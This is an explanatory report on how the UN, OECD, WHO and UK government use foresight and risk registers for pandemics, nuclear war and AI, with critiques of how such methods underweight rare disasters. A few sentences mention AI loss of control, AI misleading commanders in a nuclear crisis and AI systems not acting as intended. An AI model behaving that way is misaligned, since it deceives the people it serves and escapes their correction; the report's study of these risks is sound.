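# How the UN, the OECD and national governments have handled unlikely catastrophes in foresight exercises: pandemics, nuclear war and AI

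## How governments and international bodies study the future

Strategic foresight is the organised study of several possible futures to improve decisions in the present. Its practitioners do not claim to know which future will happen. Governments use it when they set long-term policy, as do international bodies such as the United Nations (UN) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 member countries compare policies and agree common standards. Part of the method comes from Cold War military planning. In the 1950s and 1960s, Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, wrote scenarios of nuclear war and called the practice "thinking the unthinkable". *Imagining the future of pandemics and epidemics* (2022), a foresight study by the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, uses the same phrase.

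A scenario describes one possible future, and planners usually test their plans against a set of them. A forecast states how likely an event is by a given date, and anyone can score its accuracy once the date has passed. Many governments also keep a national risk assessment, which lists possible emergencies and rates each for likelihood and impact.

### A new pandemic, studied three ways

WHO's foresight study began in June 2021, when the agency hired Arup, an engineering and consulting firm, to write scenarios for COVID-19 and other infectious threats over the next three to five years. The team chose 20 factors that drive a pandemic, covering the virus (such as how easily it spreads), the response (such as access to vaccines) and the surrounding world (such as trust in public institutions). For each factor, the team wrote three to five short, mutually exclusive statements of how things might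 develop. It then paired statements from different factors and scored each pair from −3 (the two conflict) to +3 (they reinforce each other). For example, a virus that spreads more easily fits badly with a highly effective, widely available vaccine.

Even with only three statements for each of 20 factors, there are about 3.5 billion possible combinations. Software can find the internally consistent ones, but people still have to choose among them, and the team chose four. In "Happy Days", new pandemics appear without becoming a global crisis. In "Heartbreak Hotel", a second pandemic arrives while COVID-19 is getting worse. WHO attached no probabilities to the scenarios and asked readers to treat all four as equally likely. Every statement the team wrote under the heading of new pandemic risk has at least one new pandemic appearing, so the exercise did not consider whether one would come.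 It produced descriptions of what the world might have to cope with, and recommendations.

To estimate the chance of a pandemic, a forecaster first needs a question with a deadline and a rule for settling it, such as whether WHO will declare a pandemic emergency over a new pathogen before the end of 2031. Past frequency gives a first estimate. WHO counts COVID-19 as at least the sixth global pandemic since 1918. Six in the 104 years to 2022 is about 0.058 a year, and if pandemics arrive at a steady rate, the chance of at least one of any severity in a five-year period is 1 − e^(−0.058 × 5), or about 25%. According to a government planning paper published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the influenza of 1918–19 was "by far the most serious" of the past influenza pandemics and killed 2–3% of the people who caught it. Counting only that pandemic lowers the five-year chance to about 5%. The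 forecaster would then adjust for what has changed since, including the growth in travel and the human expansion into animal habitats that lead WHO to expect more frequent pandemics.

Evaluators can score a forecast once its deadline passes. A common rule, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 25% forecast of a pandemic scores 0.5625 if the pandemic happens and 0.0625 if it does not. Judging a forecaster's skill takes many questions, because the score on a single one is weak evidence.

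British officials take an approach in between, planning against a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst version of a risk that they judge plausible after setting aside highly unlikely extremes (UK government, *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register*, 2026). They write the scenario first, then estimate how likely it is and how much harm it would do. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition* (2025) uses the same order for health hazards. For a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, "disease X", officials assume that up to half the population falls ill. They put the likelihood at 5–25% over five years, the second-highest of five bands, and the impact in the top band, "catastrophic".

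The 2025 edition of the UK's National Risk Register estimated that an unmitigated respiratory pandemic would put 1.34 million people in hospital and kill 840,000, figures the government repeats in a later policy paper on pandemics. In an earlier edition, the Cabinet Office, which publishes the register, assumed that 4% of people with symptoms would need hospital care and 2.5% would die. If half of a population of about 67 million had symptoms, those rates would give roughly the same totals.

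The British likelihood band includes both of the crude estimates above, but this is weak support at best, because those estimates rest on a handful of events. The band is also imprecise, since it covers both a 6% chance and a 24% chance.

### From a long list to a published report

Most exercises follow similar stages, though few include all of them. They usually begin with horizon scanning, a systematic search for threats, opportunities and emerging issues. *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight*, from the UK's Government Office for Science, describes part of this search as looking for weak signals, which are small or surprising changes that may turn out to belong to a larger pattern. Scanners read widely and hold brainstorming sessions. WHO's team identified 25 trends at this stage, from ageing populations to the spread of artificial intelligence (AI).

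Scanning yields a long list of risks, which the organisers have to shorten. For its Global Risk Report, a worldwide opinion survey, the United Nations (2024) reviewed more than 40 earlier risk reports and cut over 100 candidate risks to 28 through consultations and "red team" exercises, in which participants attack a draft to find its weak points. This stage deserves more attention than it gets, because a risk cut here is never rated, however bad it might be.

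People then rate what is left through surveys, panels or the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. In a Delphi exercise, each expert answers a questionnaire anonymously, perhaps giving the probability of an event and a reason. The organisers send everyone a summary of the answers, often the middle value and the spread, along with some of the reasons. Each expert may then revise their answers, and the rounds repeat until the answers settle. Anonymity should keep a senior or forceful participant from swaying the rest, but it takes experiments to find out whether it leads to good estimates of rare events. The UK government uses panels instead. Experts from industry, charities, universities and local bodies review the ratings in the register, and officials say this mix helps them avoid groupthink.

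Some exercises go on to write scenarios. The Government Office for Science teaches a simpler technique than WHO's grid. Planners pick two large uncertainties, such as whether Britain leads or follows in innovation and whether nations are open or closed to each other, and use them as the axes of a chart with a scenario in each of its four corners. They then test a policy in each scenario to see where it fails. The OECD's *Strategic Foresight Toolkit for Resilient Public Policy* offers 25 possible disruptions for the years 2030 to 2050 and a similar process for questioning assumptions and stress-testing strategies.

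Foresight teams normally include a scenario if they judge it plausible, meaning that it could happen, without giving it a numerical probability. WHO wanted plausible scenarios partly for diplomatic reasons, because such scenarios help win the support of the people who will have to use them.

Approval and publication are the last steps. At the OECD, national delegates sit on the committees and working parties that direct the work, a permanent staff drafts the analysis, and outside experts advise informally. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is, according to its web page, the external version of the government's own National Security Risk Assessment. Officials leave some highly sensitive subjects out of the register, and readers cannot tell how much is missing.

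Averaging survey answers, repeating Delphi rounds and negotiating a text between governments are very different activities, but all are consensus methods because their results are what the participants agree on. Organisers tend to count this as a benefit. The Government Office for Science lists building consensus among the reasons to do foresight, and WHO wanted its pandemic study to build consensus on what the world should do together.

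### Who does the work

Several parts of the UN study the future separately. WHO ran its first foresight initiative in 2021, the UN Development Programme collects early signals of change, and the UN gave the 2026 edition of its risk survey to 1,300 people in 155 countries. *Foresight in the time of COVID-19* (Gariboldi, Lin and colleagues, 2020) described foresight as underused in health policy across the Western Pacific.

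The OECD has a Strategic Foresight Unit in the office of its Secretary-General. Since 2014 it has held an annual meeting of government foresight practitioners from around the world, the OECD Government Foresight Community. The unit also works with the OECD's AI policy staff on the *AI Futures* programme, which draws on a standing group of experts.

National arrangements vary. In Britain, the Government Office for Science promotes foresight and the Cabinet Office runs the risk register. Canada has a dedicated foresight body, Policy Horizons Canada, and Singapore has the Centre for Strategic Futures. Sitra, a public innovation fund, does much of the work in Finland. In the United States, the Director of National Intelligence published *Global Trends 2040*, a long-term outlook from the intelligence agencies.

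### Tail risk and expected loss

Tail risk is the chance of an outcome far worse than the typical one. On a graph of possible pandemics by number of deaths, most of the probability lies over the milder ones, and a thin tail extends towards the deadliest.

Expected loss, the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, is a simple way to compare rare disasters with common ones. A 1% chance of 100 million deaths carries an expected loss of one million deaths (0.01 × 100,000,000), the same as a disaster that is certain to kill one million people. The two feel very different, though. The rare disaster has a 99% chance of not happening, and if it doesn't happen, whoever funded the preparations has to justify the spending.

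Suppose, with invented figures, that over some period there is a 10% chance of a pandemic that kills one million people and a 1% chance of one that kills 100 million. The first adds 100,000 deaths to the expected loss and the second adds a million, so planners who ignore the second as too unlikely leave out about nine-tenths of the expected loss. The estimate also depends heavily on the probability of the worst case. If that probability is 0.1% instead of 1%, the larger pandemic adds only 100,000 deaths, and few experts could say with confidence which figure is right.

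A pandemic could plausibly kill 100 million people. The British scenario of 840,000 deaths amounts to about 1.25% of the population, and the same share of the world's 8.2 billion people is roughly 100 million. According to a British influenza planning document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), there is no known link between how easily a flu virus spreads and how severe it is. A new virus could therefore be both highly contagious and severe, and the document describes pandemics "significantly more serious than the reasonable worst case" as possible. If half the British population fell ill and 10% of those people died, the toll would be about 3.4 million.

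The reasonable worst case deliberately excludes very unlikely catastrophes. The UK government argues that this keeps preparations proportionate, which is a fair point, since no health service can keep beds ready for every imaginable disaster. Expected loss also has weaknesses as a guide. It treats 100 million deaths as exactly a hundred times as bad as one million, although a disaster on that scale might also bring down the hospitals, food supplies and governments that people would need to recover. It also takes the probability as given, though for the rarest events that is the least reliable part of the calculation.

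### Pandemics, nuclear war and AI

Pandemics, nuclear war and AI belong together because technology can cause or worsen each of them, the damage would cross borders, and at their worst they could become a global catastrophe, a disaster that kills a large share of humanity. Many forecasting studies set the threshold at 10%, which today means more than 800 million people. National risk registers also call far smaller events "catastrophic", such as a national power cut in the British register. The three dangers can also worsen one another. For example, an AI system might help someone design a pathogen or mislead commanders in a nuclear crisis.

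The histories of pandemics, nuclear war and AI have little in common. Pandemics have happened many times, and WHO estimates that mammals and birds carry 1.7 million unknown viruses, up to 850,000 of which might be able to infect people. But a pandemic could also start with a laboratory accident or an engineered pathogen, and the history of natural outbreaks is a poor guide to either. British officials already assess deliberate attacks separately from natural disease, looking two years ahead for malicious risks, because these change quickly, and five years ahead for other risks.

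The only nuclear weapons used in war are the two that the United States dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. Both bombings happened within four days, in a war where only one side had them, so they are a poor guide to how likely a war between two nuclear-armed states is or how it would unfold. No state has used nuclear weapons in war in the eight decades since, which might mean that deterrence works or that the world has been lucky.

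No AI system has caused a global catastrophe, so any estimate of the probability of one rests on argument and judgement. Experts' concerns include deliberate misuse and loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The UK government classes AI as a chronic risk, meaning a pressure that weakens a country over years. It assesses chronic risks by a different method from sudden emergencies, but officials also consider how AI could worsen an emergency such as a cyber attack.

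## The case that methods built on agreement underweight rare disasters

Estimates for nuclear war and AI rest largely on judgement, so they depend heavily on how organisers collect and combine people's judgements. Some critics believe that the usual methods give rare disasters too little weight. They argue that rare extreme events account for much of the expected harm, but that a typical exercise removes these events or reduces their weight at four points: when participants screen scenarios for plausibility, when organisers average the answers, when officials score likelihood and impact, and when governments approve the text. They also argue that nothing later in the process corrects for this.

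The first premise of the argument comes from statisticians of extreme events. The rest comes mainly from Sam Hilton, a former civil servant and research affiliate at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), and from Paul Goodwin and George Wright's *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events* (2010).

### Rare extremes and expected harm

The critics believe that real disasters resemble the invented pandemic figures above, where the rarer and deadlier event accounted for most of the expected loss. Their best evidence concerns epidemics. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) analysed 72 epidemics, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19, and concluded that the death tolls are "extremely fat-tailed". This means that the probability of an epidemic falls so slowly as its death toll rises that a few huge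 epidemics account for most of the deaths. Car accidents are different, since no single crash changes the yearly death toll much.

A power law describes such a tail. If an epidemic kills more than some threshold of u people, the chance that it kills more than x is (u/x)^α, and a smaller α means a fatter tail. One estimate from the same 72 epidemics puts α at 0.344. At that value, a tenfold increase in the death toll makes an epidemic only about 2.2 times less likely (10^0.344 ≈ 2.2), so each tenfold step up in size adds about 4.5 times as much expected loss as the step before. If the curve stops at today's world population of 8.2 billion, about 94% of the expected deaths come from epidemics that kill more than 100 million people. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb et al., 2020) argues that a single "best estimate" is close to useless for a quantity like this, because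 the average lies so far out in the tail that almost nobody ever observes it.

That 94% is correct only if the curve keeps its shape well beyond most of the data, which is the weakest part of the premise. The 0.344 estimate comes from *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020), a reply to Cirillo and Taleb that reanalysed their data and found that a truncated log-normal curve might explain the data equally well. A log-normal curve also has a heavy tail, but it gives the very largest epidemics a lower probability, and so a smaller share of the expected loss. Seventy-two events are too few to show which curve is right, and large epidemics are too infrequent for new ones to help much. Biological research could probably help more, by showing whether a pathogen can be both very lethal and easily spread. For nuclear war and AI, the premise rests on arguments about how bad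 the worst outcome could be.

### Four steps that remove or shrink the extremes

Suppose the government of a country with 50 million people is compiling a risk register and deciding whether to include an engineered virus that could kill five million of them.

Screening scenarios for plausibility can exclude the worst disasters. For example, a panel that finds no precedent for an engineered pandemic might choose a severe influenza that would kill 200,000 people instead. If the engineered pandemic would kill 5 million and each has a 1% chance, the panel has cut the expected loss it considers from 50,000 deaths to 2,000, although nobody on it has shown that the engineered virus is impossible.

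British officials once made a similar choice. Hilton quotes the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson, who told a House of Commons committee in 2011 that the true worst case was a bird flu that spread between people and killed 60% of those who caught it. Planners considered this "almost unpreparable for" and used the 1918 influenza instead, because the National Health Service could plan for it at a reasonable cost. If the bird flu infected half the British population, about 20 million people would die, compared with 840,000 in the register's later scenario. Hilton objects that officials then use a scenario chosen for hospital planning to compare the sizes of different risks, as if it were an objective measure.

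**Averaging.** Suppose the virus passes the screen. Nine of ten experts put its chance at 0.1% over five years, while the tenth, who has worked with the relevant laboratory techniques, says 10%. The median, which Delphi organisers often report, is 0.1%, which gives an expected loss of 5,000 deaths. The mean is 1.09%, which gives about 54,500.

The criticism is therefore too broad if it covers all averaging, because an ordinary average still reflects the dissenter's warning, while a median discards it. Repeated rounds can also reduce the warning's influence. If the dissenter drops to 1% after seeing that nine colleagues disagree, the average falls to 0.19%. That is a loss only if the dissenter knew something the others didn't.

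Officials now rate the virus from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for impact. On the current British likelihood scale, anything below 0.2% scores 1 and anything above 25% scores 5. On the scale of deaths that Hilton examined, 41 to 200 deaths score 3 and more than 1,000 score 5. With the panel's median probability, the virus scores 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact. A flood with a 30% chance of killing 100 people scores 5 for likelihood and 3 for impact. Many organisations multiply the two numbers, which gives the flood 15 and the virus 5, although the expected toll is 30 deaths for the flood and 5,000 for the virus.

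The scale's cap is part of the problem because it gives five million deaths the same score as 1,001. Hilton calculated that if the scale continued in the same pattern, COVID-19 would have reached level 7 or 8 by early 2021. The register's scenario of 840,000 deaths would reach level 9.

Multiplying likelihood by impact scores causes a separate error. Each step on both British scales is roughly a fivefold increase, so expected loss follows the sum of the two scores. A risk that scores 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact has about the same expected loss as one that scores 3 on both, provided the first risk's impact is near the bottom of the top band. Both pairs add up to 6, but their products are 5 and 9, so multiplying ranks the rare disaster lower. The British register avoids this error by plotting the two scores on a grid and leaving readers to weigh them, but it still caps the impact score.

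The draft register then goes to the ministries for approval. The health ministry would have to pay for the preparations, and the interior ministry worries about alarming the public. Either can ask for softer wording, and no one has much reason to defend the original, so the entry shrinks to a sentence about evolving biological threats.

The evidence that this happens in Britain is indirect. Hilton's interviewees and a 2019 report from the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology raised the concern that departments overplay or underplay risks to change their priority. A department that wants a bigger budget has a reason to exaggerate, so approval could make a rare risk look larger as well as smaller. Better evidence comes from the UN's climate panel, whose summaries governments approve line by line.

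### The critique of Britain's risk assessment

The fullest critique of a single national system is the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Risk management in the UK* (2020), by Caroline Baylon and Hilton. They interviewed a dozen current and former civil servants, mostly before COVID-19, about the National Security Risk Assessment, the classified document on which the public register is based. Hilton updated the findings in written evidence to a parliamentary committee in February 2021.

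One complaint was that in 2019 officials cut the period they assessed from five years to two and removed much of the longer-term analysis. A danger with a 0.01% chance this year and a 1% chance a decade from now would get little weight under that rule, which is a problem for new technologies in particular. Politics was partly responsible. In earlier evidence from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Future of Humanity Institute, Hilton, the philosopher Toby Ord and Haydn Belfield reported that politicians had not used the long-term information that researchers collected for them, so officials had little incentive to produce more. Interviewees also said that ministers care most about risks that might occur while they are in office. The UK government has since returned to five years for risks that nobody causes deliberately.

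Hilton also thinks assessors looked back over too short a period. They added volcanic ash to the assessment only in 2012, after the Icelandic eruptions of 2010 and 2011, although an eruption in the 1780s had given good evidence that it was a serious danger.

The second main complaint concerns risks whose likelihood nobody can estimate well. The assessment listed only risks more likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. Hilton pointed out that such a cut-off works only if assessors can estimate likelihood fairly accurately, and that they end up excluding poorly understood risks on the basis of "extremely speculative estimates". Suppose one expert puts a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 a year and another at 1 in 100 million. If they compromise halfway in orders of magnitude, at about 1 in 316,000, the risk drops off the list. The ordinary average, about 1 in 2,000, would keep it on. Hilton also thought the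 cut-off inconsistent with other British safety rules. The safety regulator asked nuclear power stations to keep the risk of killing any one member of the public below about 1 in 100,000 a year, while the assessment used the same figure to leave out events that could kill millions.

The critics tie these faults to a specific mistake in the 2017 register, which put the toll from emerging infectious diseases other than influenza at up to 100 deaths, three years before COVID-19. The officials Hilton interviewed thought the estimate was justifiable on the evidence of the time. Hilton disagreed, citing academic papers and international risk reports from before 2018 warning that non-influenza pandemics could kill millions.

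Old figures can also stay in use for years. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, said the 2023 register's pandemic scenario still used hospitalisation and death rates from a 2011 influenza strategy and seemed too mild. It also criticised the register for leaving AI out of its acute risks, even though AI could worsen accidents and cyber attacks.

Twelve interviews are a small sample, and CSER exists to study extreme risks, so its researchers were likely to conclude that such risks are neglected. They also acknowledged having the benefit of hindsight. But anyone can check the method's horizon, cut-off and capped scale, and engineers with no particular stake in studying catastrophes reached some of the same conclusions. In 2021 the Cabinet Office commissioned a review that led to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*. Its reviewers advised officials to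 assess a range of scenarios for each risk and to stop letting likelihood drive their priorities, because it is often so uncertain.

They also warned that a single worst case can hide cumulative risk. If a pandemic could take ten forms, each with a 1% chance, officials who assess only one form will record 1%, although the chance of at least one occurring is nearly 10%. The Cabinet Office adopted many of the academy's recommendations in its next assessment, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry later called for a move away from single worst-case scenarios.

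Hilton nonetheless judged the British process more thorough than most countries'. Other governments may do worse, or may publish too little for critics to examine.

### Why forecasting methods struggle with rare events

Goodwin and Wright asked whether any method can produce well-calibrated probabilities for rare, high-impact events. For example, when a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain, it rains on 10% of those days.

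Goodwin and Wright identified six obstacles to forecasting rare events. The first is a lack of similar past events to count. The second is that the record of past events may be out of date or may contain no extremes, because extremes are rare. The third is that forecasters may choose the wrong statistical model. If share prices followed a normal distribution, a fall as large as the crash of October 1987 would happen once in several billion lifetimes of the universe. The other three are errors in people's thinking: mistaken beliefs about cause and effect, mental shortcuts that distort estimates, and "frame blindness", the habit of looking at a problem from only one angle.

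Expertise alone does not solve these problems. Weather forecasters estimate probabilities well because they forecast constantly and soon learn whether they were right. Experts who assess the risk of a major nuclear accident may never get that feedback, so Goodwin and Wright argued that no one can assume their estimates are accurate.

They then reviewed eight approaches, including statistical models, expert judgement, Delphi, prediction markets and scenario planning, and found weaknesses in all of them. They worried most about events that participants never think of, which in effect get a probability of zero. They had seen this happen in a scenario exercise they ran for the mortgage business of a large European bank, only months before the American market in subprime mortgages (loans to risky borrowers) collapsed. None of the directors taking part recognised the factors that could lead to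 the collapse, and the bank was considering lending more to such borrowers.

This supports the critics less than it first appears to, because Goodwin and Wright did not blame agreement in particular. Statistical models and lone experts have the same trouble with rare events. Goodwin and Wright found that only Delphi and scenario planning challenge people's thinking through argument. In the studies they cited, Delphi groups were more accurate than simply pooling separate individual judgements in twelve comparisons, less accurate in two and level in two. However, many of those studies used students and simplified tasks, and results on ordinary questions may not carry over to rare disasters.

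In one Delphi experiment, people who saw the reasons behind other panellists' answers changed their own less often than people who saw only numbers, but their changes tended to be improvements. Most real Delphi exercises circulate only the numbers, so a lone expert with good evidence has little chance to persuade anyone.

The strongest reason to doubt the second premise is that the errors may not all run in one direction. Goodwin and Wright noted that people tend to overrate events that are vivid, recent or prominent in the news, and may give almost no probability to events that have never happened. By that reasoning, panels might overrate pandemics for some years after COVID-19 and underrate an AI catastrophe, unless heavy news coverage raises their AI estimates too.

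If organisers of real exercises kept the original long list of risks, every expert's first answer and each later draft, researchers could check whether extreme risks lose more weight than ordinary ones, and at which step. Groups could also forecast large numbers of moderately rare events. If a group rated 1,000 events at 1% each and the ratings were accurate, about ten would happen. If thirty did, the group would be underrating them. Experiments on group judgement can test parts of the process more quickly, though seldom with such high stakes.

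### Whether later stages restore the lost weight

The third premise is that planners work with the scenarios that remain after the earlier steps. According to official guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), departments first agree on a reasonable worst-case scenario and only then fill in a spreadsheet with its likelihood and impacts. The planning assumptions therefore describe the scenario that was selected. Expert groups challenge the assessments, but they mostly check the scores of scenarios that officials have already chosen.

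The Royal Academy of Engineering found that the British method seemed to assume that preparing for the reasonable worst case would also cover milder, more probable versions of the same risk. That assumption leaves out versions worse than the reasonable worst case. Hilton added that no central body made sure departments had adequate plans, and that the 2011 influenza strategy was built around one scenario and never discussed lockdowns.

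The main reply is that governments don't need to foresee a particular disaster to prepare for it. The UK government plans for consequences that many emergencies share, such as casualties and the loss of essential services, and it keeps national stockpiles and response teams for use whatever the cause. Hospitals would still have some spare capacity if an engineered virus missing from the register caused an outbreak. But preparations for 840,000 deaths might fail completely at 20 million. A government could test this by running an exercise far beyond its reasonable worst case and recording which services collapse, and at what point.

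A more fundamental doubt is whether the ratings affect preparation much. Suzanne Raine, a former head of Britain's Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, wrote in a 2021 article for RUSI, a defence and security think tank in London, that governments can be caught out either because they misread the information or because they read it correctly and choose not to act. Before COVID-19, Britain's register had identified a pandemic as the most significant risk, yet the country was still poorly prepared. Comparing what governments spend on risks they rate highly with what they spend on risks they leave out would help show how much the ratings matter. If the difference is small, correcting the weight given to rare disasters would do little to make people safer.

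## Three replies to that case

Some people who write long-range warnings for governments share Raine's doubt about whether ratings matter. They think the warnings were good enough and that the people who received them failed to act. Defenders of scenario planning object that scenarios carry no probabilities and so cannot give a disaster too little weight. Some scholars of risk believe that rare disasters already get more attention than they deserve.

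### The warnings were there and nobody acted

Mathew Burrows was the main author of *Global Trends 2025*, a long-term outlook that the US National Intelligence Council published in 2008. In the Atlantic Council's *US policymakers knew a pandemic was coming* (2020), he pointed out that a whole page of the outlook described a pandemic. Its writers expected a new disease to emerge in a crowded area where people live close to animals, such as parts of China or Southeast Asia. They expected officials to recognise it late and travellers without symptoms to carry it abroad. In their worst case, tens of millions of Americans died. Twenty million deaths would have been about one American in fifteen, roughly five times the share that dies in the British register's pandemic scenario, so in this case the official process did not cut the extreme scenario.

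Three directors of national intelligence repeated the warning between 2009 and 2019. Officials and researchers also ran dozens of simulations, some of which anticipated later failures, according to Scientific American's *Two Decades of Pandemic War Games Failed to Account for Donald Trump*.

Burrows blames the lack of any routine connecting foresight with decisions. While these warnings were circulating, the US government cut its disease-control programme in China to three American experts and a few local staff. Burrows wants someone with no departmental interest to sit with senior decision-makers and remind them of the threats they are ignoring.

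Some British evidence also supports this view. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report*, all four UK governments knew in early 2020 that, in the reasonable worst case, up to 80% of people would be infected and the loss of life would be very heavy. They still did not speed up their response, and the inquiry called February 2020 "a lost month".

Better foresight methods might be a poor investment for a government that acts on few of its warnings. Suppose, using invented figures, that officials identify half of all serious dangers and act on one in ten of those. They are then prepared for 5% of serious dangers. If better methods let them identify 90%, that would rise to only 9%, while acting on half of the existing warnings would raise it to 25%. But for a government that already acts on 80% of its warnings, the same improvement in methods would raise preparedness from 40% to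 72%.

The calculation treats identifying a danger and acting on it as separate steps, but in Britain the second depended on the first. According to City AM's *Covid-19 Inquiry*, the inquiry concluded that the outbreaks of SARS and MERS, two earlier coronavirus diseases, had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable, and that leaving one out of the risk assessments was "a fundamental error". Britain had a plan for influenza instead, which officials dropped almost at once, according to ABC News' *Inquiry finds Britain was ill-prepared for COVID-19 pandemic and failed its citizens*, so ministers who wanted to act had no suitable plan. The science writer Philip Ball argues that many experts, with the 1918 influenza in mind, prepared to care for the sick and gave little thought to stopping the spread.

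The scoring method may also have caused delay. Mark Sedwill, then Britain's most senior civil servant, told the inquiry that the government moved slowly because it focused too much on how likely the worst case was, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*.

General warnings are also hard to act on. Dahl (2020), in *Warnings Unheeded, Again*, compared COVID-19 with the attacks of 11 September 2001 and found that leaders had plenty of long-range warning before both but lacked specific, timely intelligence. In testimony in January 2019, the intelligence director warned of a pandemic alongside cyber threats, weapons of mass destruction and environmental change. A year later, the intelligence officer who first briefed President Trump on the new virus said it did not appear very deadly. Dahl also blames Trump for not listening,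 but adds that one president's failings cannot explain similar failures in many other countries.

Burrows concedes that perhaps no policymaker can absorb the long list of threats that the intelligence agencies produce each year. That weakens the claim that methods hardly matter, because an unranked list gives a minister no reason to start with one item rather than another. In King's College London's *Learning to be less surprised by surprises like Covid-19*, David Omand, a former British intelligence chief, argues that a warning should show how current policies would fail, for instance by comparing the pandemic plan with the supply of protective equipment. That requires a more detailed scenario as well as a more attentive minister. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended both a wider range of scenarios and a Cabinet Office that monitors other departments' preparations and takes unsolved problems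 to senior ministers.

### Scenarios are not forecasts

If Sedwill was right, attaching a likelihood to a scenario can give ministers a reason to wait. Many scenario planners prefer not to give one. According to the OECD's *Strategic Foresight for Better Policies* (2019), a guide for senior officials, foresight teams choose scenarios because they help in making robust policies, not because they are likely. Foresight is partly meant to make officials consider disruptions they might otherwise dismiss.

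By that standard, planners include an unlikely future if they would learn something by preparing for it. An engineered pandemic with a 0.1% chance can be one of four scenarios, which gives it far more of the planners' time than its probability alone would justify. If so, scenario exercises remedy the neglect of rare disasters.

There is also a technical reason to leave probabilities out. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures for AI and excludes any estimate of their likelihood. The office built them from six uncertainties, such as how capable AI becomes and how far countries cooperate, and placed each on a five-point scale, which allows 5^6 = 15,625 combinations. If all were equally likely, each would have a 0.0064% chance, however ordinary or strange it looked. The office also expects the real future to mix elements of several scenarios,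 or to move from one to another. Probabilities for the five scenarios would not add up to 100%, because the scenarios can overlap and do not cover everything that could happen.

In *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, James Derbyshire found support for the same position in the work of the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who proposed asking how surprised a person would be if an event happened. Someone who thinks of a new possibility must lower the probability of the others, but need not change how surprising they would be. Shackle's approach therefore suits a planner who knows the list of dangers is incomplete.

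Leaving out the numbers can also make agreement easier. Members of the OECD's expert group on the future of AI disagree about how likely AI is to exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and about when. But experts broadly agree that governments should plan for it.

But planners who refuse to give probabilities still have to choose scenarios. For its first set of AI scenarios, made in 2023, the Government Office for Science began with 32 combinations, removed those it judged implausible or incoherent, and asked experts to vote on the remaining 13, which left five. A future outside those five has no influence when policies are tested against them, just as if someone had given it a probability of zero. The screening did keep an extreme scenario, since one of the current five involves severe risks from AI systems that don't act as intended. WHO went further and asked readers to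 treat its four pandemic scenarios as equally likely, which amounts to weighting them. The defence also doesn't cover national risk registers, which publish likelihoods.

The defence also assumes that people asked for a "plausible" future think more widely than people asked for a "probable" one. Derbyshire later helped to test this in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025), which recruited 264 people with university-level qualifications through an online platform. Each person studied two diagrams, one simple and one complex, of the forces that affect COVID-19 deaths in England and house prices in the UK. They saw the current figure, then gave a high and a low value for a date six months to a year away. The study asked one group for "surprising" values, another for "plausible" values and a third for "probable" values. The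 table shows the average gap between the high and low values.

| Wording | House price, simple diagram | House price, complex diagram | Monthly deaths, simple diagram | Monthly deaths, complex diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprising | £174,251 | £212,619 | 39,935 | 10,120 |
| Plausible | £100,123 | £82,857 | 4,032 | 10,739 |
| Probable | £66,413 | £85,378 | 5,123 | 5,172 |

On house prices, "surprising" produced ranges about twice as wide as "plausible" or "probable" did. "Plausible" produced a slightly wider range than "probable", and on deaths the difference between those two was not statistically significant. So a planner who asks for extreme but plausible outcomes, as in the most common scenario method, may get little more than fairly likely ones.

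The result for deaths is weaker than the headline finding implies. Derbyshire and colleagues report a significant effect of "surprising" on both topics, but the figure of 39,935 has a standard deviation of more than 124,000, so a few enormous guesses probably account for most of that figure. With the complex diagram, "surprising" and "plausible" gave almost the same range. The participants were not experts, and nobody checked whether wider ranges led to better plans. Experiments with real planning teams and longer time horizons would be a better guide.

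Planners may not have to choose between plausibility and probability. Ramirez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, reviewed the history of both terms and argued that the field should combine them instead of dividing into rival schools. For example, planners could include a scenario without assigning it a probability, then ask forecasters how likely particular events in it are. Nobody can say how likely a whole AI "take-off" scenario is, but a forecaster can estimate the chance that AI outperforms experts at nearly all mental tasks by 2030. This would meet the technical objection and still show readers roughly how seriously to take the scenario.

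Scenario planners have done little to show that their method works. In *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, written for the American foreign-policy think tank fp21, Thomas Scherer drew on more than 100 books and articles. He found strong evidence for statistical prediction and for forecasting by trained people, but little for foresight, whose practitioners showed little interest in evaluating it. He took this as a reason for caution and more research, not for abandoning foresight. Planners can fairly reply that accuracy is the wrong test because their method doesn't make predictions, but they then need another test, such as whether departments that tested their policies against scenarios coped better with later shocks than departments that did not.

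### Rare catastrophes already get too much attention

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, argued that when an outcome arouses strong emotions, people focus on how bad it would be and pay little attention to how likely it is. His main evidence was an experiment in which people said what they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or a chance of a painful but harmless electric shock. The typical person offered $1 to avoid a 1% chance of the loss and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For the shock, the offers were $7 and $10, so the odds made much less difference. Someone who would pay $10 to avoid a near-certain shock should pay about 10 cents to avoid a 1% chance of it, so the $7 offer was about 70 times too high. By the same test, the $1 offer to avoid the loss was between five and six times too high.

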